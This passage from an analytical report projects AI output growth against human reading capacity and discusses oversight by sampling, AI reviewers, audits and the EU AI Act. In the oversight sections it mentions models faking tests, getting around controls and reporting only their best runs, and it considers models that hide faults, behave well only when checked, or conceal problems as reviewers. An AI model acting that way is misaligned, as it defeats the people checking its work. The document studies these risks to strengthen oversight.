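For all literate adults reading for an hour a day, F was 3.0 in mid-2026. If output grows fivefold a year, F would fall to 1 in 1.09 / 1.60 = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

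| Growth of output per year | Passes 1 hour of reading a day | Passes 8 hours | Passes all 15 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | August 2027 | December 2029 | August 2030 |
| Fivefold | February 2027 | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| Tenfold | December 2026 | November 2027 | February 2028 |

If people read for 15 hours a day instead of one, the crossing comes only 20 months later at fivefold growth. Counting only visible output, which is 14 trillion tokens a day, makes each date in that row about seven months later.

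The dates also depend on the starting level. Output in mid-2026 could have been from 14 trillion to 105 trillion tokens a day, or 175 trillion at Thompson's assumed share of 25%. If output grows fivefold a year, it would exceed what people could read in all their waking hours in May 2029 from the lowest level and in October 2027 from the highest. An error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead the projection goes, so the dates for an hour of reading, which come soonest, are the most reliable.

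AI output long ago exceeded what developers could read. In mid-2026, developers reading for an hour a day could together read 1.6% of it. If output grows fivefold a year and the number of developers stays the same, that share will fall to 0.3% after one year and 0.07% after two.

### Could electricity stop the growth?

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate how many tokens the electricity for AI could support in 2028. They start from the upper projection for AI's electricity use in the United States, 326 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and divide it by 0.0005 watt-hours (Wh) per token:

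326 trillion Wh / 0.0005 Wh = 650 quadrillion tokens a year

That is about 1.8 quadrillion tokens a day, or 225,000 for each of 8 billion people. An average adult would need about 12 hours to read 225,000 tokens.

The electricity limit would come too late to prevent any of the crossings above. If all literate adults read throughout their waking hours, they could read about 1.6 quadrillion tokens a day, slightly less than the electricity could support. At fivefold growth, output would pass that reading capacity about a month before it reached the electricity limit.

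The paper defines tokens to include both input and output, but it takes its energy figure from measurements per output token. The limit therefore makes most sense as a limit on output. If it covered input too, and 5% of the tokens were output, the electricity would support only 90 trillion output tokens a day. Fivefold growth would reach that level in January 2027.

The weakest assumption, which the paper calls deliberately conservative, is that energy per token stays at its 2024 level. The table changes one assumption at a time.

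| Assumption | Tokens per person per day | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 225,000 | 12 |
| US AI uses 165 TWh, the lower projection | 114,000 | 6 |
| Training takes 35% of the electricity | 146,000 | 8 |
| Other countries have 45% of the computing power | 409,000 | 22 |
| Each token takes 0.002 Wh, the highest measured value | 56,000 | 3 |
| Each token takes 0.0001 Wh, the lowest measured value | 1.1 million | 59 |
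| Energy per token halves every year from 2024 | 3.6 million | 190 |

The last row is only an illustration, but Pichai says Google's newest AI chips do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. Four doublings would raise the limit 16-fold and delay reaching it by 1.7 years at fivefold annual growth.

Longer inputs would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate one-fortieth as many tokens per second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. If the chips draw the same power in both cases, each output token takes 40 times as much electricity. So widespread use of agents, which often work with long inputs, could bring AI output to its electricity limit much earlier than the published figure suggests.

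Litowitz and colleagues conclude that AI output in 2024 was limited by a shortage of installed hardware rather than energy. American AI used about 65 TWh that year, enough for 44,500 tokens per person per day, but the world was using only about 125 tokens per person per day.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models of a fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more chips and each new generation does more work. If output grew only as fast as this capacity, F would fall by 70% a year instead of 80%, and output would pass what people could read in all their waking hours in August 2029 instead of October 2028.

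Google's spending suggests a similar rate. According to Pichai, the company's capital spending grew about sixfold between 2022 and 2026, or by 56% a year. In remarks on the first quarter of 2026, he said its latest chip for running models delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the one before. If Google introduced such a chip every year and spent the same share of the money on running models, the capacity it bought would grow 2.8-fold a year. Its API volume grew 4.6-fold, so the company must also have used smaller models, cached more text or moved chips from other work.

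A chip shortage should slow output more than the total number of tokens processed. A model can process all the tokens of a new prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time (or a few at a time, if a smaller model drafts them first). For each step, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again. Caching lets an agent reread old text with little computation, but doesn't remove the work of writing new text. The reported totals could therefore keep growing fast after output has slowed.

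Epoch AI thought in May 2026 that demand was outgrowing supply and that a shortage was near or had already begun. It cited Anthropic's decision to cut users' quotas at busy times and encourage them to work at quieter ones. Rijo reports that Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model in October, but Google gave no reason and may have wanted to sell subscriptions.

### Prices and budgets

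When the price of a token falls, the same budget buys more text. Litowitz and colleagues cite an analysis by Appenzeller in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold a year, from $60 per million tokens in late 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. They expect cheaper tokens to increase total use, just as more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal in the nineteenth century.

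Customers don't get the full benefit of those price cuts if they keep moving to better models. In China, the average price of using a model almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 金融界. Some prices did fall sharply. Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced a cut of three quarters for its V4-Pro model. Despite the higher average price, Chinese token use grew nearly fourfold in the six months to June. If customers paid the average price for all of these tokens, their spending grew almost eightfold.

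Company budgets may be harder to stretch. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, though he was promoting a cheaper Google model and so had a reason to stress the problem. A company that used up its annual budget in five months would need 2.4 times that budget to continue at the same rate through December. If it switched to a cheaper model instead, its token use might not fall.

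A spending limit therefore only weakly limits the amount of text. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. It calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, along with the necessary input, or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. An engineer who reached the limit could read 3% of Claude's output in eight hours, or 0.6% of Kimi's.

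Epoch AI also estimated that if all of the about 14 million developers who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need 10 trillion to 350 trillion output tokens a day. The upper figure is ten times the middle estimate for the whole world in mid-2026, so demand from programming alone could support fivefold annual growth for well over a year. But at $300 per developer per working day, with 250 working days a year, this usage would cost employers about $1.1 trillion a year.

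The same problem applies to the crossing in October 2028. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, generating as much text as all literate adults could read in their waking hours would cost about $2.3 trillion a year, excluding input tokens. If the price fell tenfold in each of two years, the same amount of text would cost $23 billion.

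## Does human oversight require people to read the output?

Human oversight does not require people to read everything AI writes, and neither does the EU's AI Act. People can check a random sample, have other models read the rest, or question developers about what their agents built. But all of these methods need somebody who reads part of the output closely and can tell whether it is wrong.

### The argument from volume

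The argument that a small readable fraction is dangerous has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what AI systems do, and they can correct a mistake only if somebody finds it.
2. To find a mistake, a person has to read the text that contains it.
3. People can read only a limited amount, and they check more slowly than they read.
4. AI already writes more than qualified people can check, and its output is growing much faster than their number.
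5. People therefore miss more and more mistakes, and some of these will cause serious harm.

The estimates for developers and laboratory staff support the claims about capacity and growth. The conclusion also depends on AI not becoming accurate fast enough to offset the growth in output. If output grows fivefold in a year, the error rate has to fall by 80% to keep the number of mistakes constant. But most of the dispute is about whether a person has to read a text to find what is wrong with it.

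AI researchers have long worried that models would produce work too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before difficulty does. A programmer who could understand any line an agent writes may still be unable to supervise it if the agent writes ten times as many lines as the programmer has time to check. They consider it meaningless to approve work without understanding it.

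### When review becomes a formality

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit on review into one inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each, and C is the reviewers' total time. Dividing C by V × L gives the readable fraction at checking speed, the share of the work they can cover. When that share stays below 1, reviewers have to skip items or check each one less carefully. They may keep approving items at the usual pace, so from the outside the institution appears to work even though its review has become nominal.

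Patent offices provide some evidence for this. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers delays the problem by less than one might expect. If the work grows by a factor of 1 + g each year and the number of reviewers is otherwise constant, multiplying their number by k buys this much time:

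delay in years = ln k / ln(1 + g)

At 30% annual growth, doubling the reviewers buys 2.6 years. At fivefold growth, it buys only five months.

Naito proposes limiting what reaches the reviewers. An institution would fix the hours its reviewers spend each week and score submissions by features that software can count, such as pages or patent claims. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend their own time, for example by waiting in person. In Naito's simulations, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The simulations use assumed inputs, and in most of them the advantage disappears if the scoring stops working within about six years.

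Naito applies this argument only where mistakes have serious consequences, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. A company's coding agents mostly don't, because tests can check part of their work and the company can avoid overload by running fewer agents, although its competitors may not do the same.

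In an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito makes the stronger claim that people who read a lot of AI text gradually come to see its patterns as normal and so notice fewer errors. If so, experienced reviewers would need more time per item than their reading speed suggests. Naito bases the claim largely on general theories of how the brain predicts what it perceives, and does not test it directly.

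### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so most coding agents probably fall outside the requirement. The requirement has not taken effect yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

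The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
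- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

None of this requires a person to read every output. Article 14 requires a check of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Since the lawmakers wrote that requirement for one kind of system, they presumably didn't mean to impose it on the others.

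Still, an overseer can't reverse a decision they never see. An employer whose system rejects 5,000 job applicants a day would have trouble claiming effective oversight if its only overseer looked at ten of those rejections. The Act also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, but gives no number for how much is enough. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these could be more specific.

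A company also can't escape the duty by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system counts as high-risk. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they will know when to do so.

### Does anyone need to read the working steps?

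Programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce, and this isn't generally considered careless. Most of what an agent writes is similarly a means to an end. Its log may contain hundreds of short commands that open files or wait for tests to finish, but the user wants only the result.

But unlike a compiler, which translates by fixed rules, an agent decides what to do at each step, and its decisions may not show in the result. If an agent runs an experiment 20 times and reports only the best run, the report looks sound, and a reader can find the other 19 runs only in the log. Bodkin and colleagues list published cases in which models took destructive actions, got around system controls or faked failing tests. In Anthropic's compiler project, the finished code showed no sign that one agent had shut itself down.

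Overseers can catch some kinds of misbehaviour without reading whole logs. Software can search for commands that delete files or change permissions, and a person can read the lines around them. This takes little time, but it finds only what somebody thought to look for.

Even if people ignored the working steps and checked only the visible output, the world's developers could check about 0.4% of it by spending an hour a day.

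### Isn't the person who asked already reading it?

Much AI text already has a human reader. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe reads the answer and soon finds out whether the recipe works. For everyday requests like this, a second reader would add little and would invade the user's privacy.

The objection is weaker when people ask for help with something they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they saved no significant time. Relying on AI may therefore make people less able to check its work.

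Experts miss errors too. Naito describes an American court case in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later overturned. In another study Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented, though both the authors and the peer reviewers had the chance to notice them.

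Even careful readers can't find some errors from the output alone. A summary of a patient's records can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an allergy. To notice the omission, a doctor has to read the records too, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Also, the person harmed by a mistake is often not the one who asked for the text.

### What a random sample can show

Opinion polls don't question everyone, and overseers can likewise estimate how often AI makes mistakes from a sample. If a share p of all items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all free of faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose reviewers check 300 items and find nothing wrong. To find the highest fault rate that is still consistent with this at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

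(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula. A clean sample of 300 gives practically the same assurance about 100,000 items as about 100 million, so the sample doesn't have to grow with AI output. This is the best answer to the argument from volume, because it shows that people can learn something reliable about text they will never read.

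Ruling out rarer faults takes much more work. The table assumes that each item is 400 tokens long and that people check 2,000 tokens an hour.

| Fault rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Items to check, all without faults | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 600,000 |

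The reading in the last row would take about 300 years of full-time work. If a fault could kill someone, one in a million items may be too many, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. Even if one item in 100,000 had the fault, the chance of finding any in the sample would be 0.3%.

A low fault rate can also mean many faulty items. At a rate of 1%, a system that produces a million items a day produces 10,000 faulty ones, and would produce 50,000 if its output grew fivefold.

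The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only half, roughly as the programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's study did, finding no faults in 300 items rules out only fault rates above 2%. Reviewers can measure their own detection rate by planting known errors among the items, as Naito suggests. But planted errors are a poor guide to faults that a model has hidden deliberately, because nobody knows what those would look like. And if a model could tell which items people would check, it could behave well on those alone.

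### Can other models read the rest?

Models read far faster than people, and companies already use them to review code. The OpenAI researcher known as roon, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that there is "really no choice" but to have another copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

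Naito objects that somebody must verify the AI reviewer, and that if another AI does it, somebody must verify that one too, until a person has to do the checking. This overstates the human effort, because a person can test an AI reviewer on a sample of its work without repeating all of it. The main risk is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer.

Suppose 1% of what a model writes is faulty. A reviewer that misses 10% of the faults reduces the rate to 0.1%. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses 80% of the faults because it makes the same mistakes, the rate falls only to 0.8%. A model from another company may help, but models trained on similar data could still make some of the same errors. A reviewer that deliberately concealed problems would be worse than having no reviewer.

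Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that AI review is adequate. They know of no documented case of a leading laboratory routinely using the research methods for supervising more capable models.

Models can also help people read more selectively. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, describes a program that uses a model to extract each relevant claim from every document in a collection. The program groups the claims into themes, summarizes them, then checks for claims the summary left out and adds them. It extracted more than 17,500 claims from 152 documents on industrial policy. A person would need about 30 hours to read them all, assuming 25 words per claim, but could look up only those behind a doubtful conclusion. Morrissey has not yet tested how many claims the program misses, so users have to trust the model on that point.

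### Auditing what developers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead of counting what they have read. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research at an AI laboratory, such as a change to how the company trains its models. The work may consist of hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code) or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. The auditors study the code and records, then question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes.

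Those people must not use AI to answer. For each important aspect, at least one of them has to be able to explain how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made the changes. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the industry can do that well.

The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's right to release and force it to withdraw earlier versions. Staff get only short notice, so they can't easily study the code just before the meeting.

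The number of audits needed is calculated in the same way as a sample size. If a tenth of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from laboratory staff. A company of this kind could provide that much staff time. It would need the same number of audits if agents wrote ten times as much code, though each audit might take longer.

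No laboratory has tried these audits yet. If every team passed a pilot, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may also hesitate to fail it. A team can explain a design well and still have missed a bug, so audits protect better against a general loss of understanding than against a single hidden fault.

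### Hiring reviewers to match the output

Economists would point out that the readable fraction is partly a choice. A company that buys more tokens can also hire more people to check what they produce. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a software company this way:

Q = A × N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

Q is the software the company produces, N is the number of engineers and T is the number of tokens each uses per month. A is general efficiency, and α and β measure how strongly output responds to engineers and tokens. The factor T^β grows as engineers use more tokens, while e^(−λT) shrinks because they spend more of their time checking. Output per engineer is highest when T = β/λ. Up to that point, engineers and tokens are complements, so each extra engineer makes additional tokens more valuable.

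With the paper's example values, β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, the peak is at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. If 1% of those tokens are output, an engineer would need 26 hours to read that output and 250 hours, more than a month's work, to check it. So even a company that followed the model exactly would leave some of the output unchecked.

The example values may be far too low for some companies. The median OpenAI researcher appears to use several times as many tokens in a day as the model allows in a month. Either these researchers are well past the point where more tokens help, or AI does so much of the reviewing that that point is much higher than the example values imply.

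The model also includes reasons why companies might hire too few reviewers. Token bills are unpredictable, so a company has to keep money in reserve. In the main version of the model, a company with less predictable bills employs fewer people and buys more tokens per person. If the uncertainty grows in proportion to planned use, the company instead buys fewer tokens and keeps about the same number of staff. In both versions, the company maximises its own output without counting harm to anyone else.

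Better AI can weaken the incentive further, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues. When a system is nearly always right, a supervisor who stops paying attention will rarely be caught, and the company has to pay more to keep people alert. Some companies may therefore prefer to rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures.

If a company's AI output grew fivefold each year, it would need five times as many reviewers each year to be able to read the same share of it. A small team could manage that for a year or two, but all companies together could not, because the number of developers grows far more slowly. Most companies would have to limit what their agents write or accept that people check a smaller share of it.

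### What the fraction tells an overseer

Someone responsible for oversight can use the readable fraction to judge which promises about human review an organisation can keep. If its reviewers have time to check only 5% of the agents' changes, it can't truthfully say that a person carefully checks them all. The fraction is an upper bound on the share people actually read, so a low fraction is firm evidence against such a claim, while a high one shows only that reviewers would have enough time, which they may spend on something else.

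The fraction of output that people read doesn't measure how many mistakes the unread part contains, how much damage they could do, or whether the readers understood what they read. Two teams that each check 5% can face very different risks if one team chooses the riskiest changes and the other takes whatever comes first.

Suppose a team's agents make 2,000 changes a month and its reviewers have time to check 100. If 60 of the changes affect payments or customer data, the reviewers can check all of those and pick 40 at random from the remaining 1,940. If those 40 have no faults, the fault rate among the 1,940 is probably below about 7%. That could still mean nearly 140 faulty changes a month. If the team can't tolerate that many, it has to spend more hours checking, test the changes another way or have its agents make fewer.
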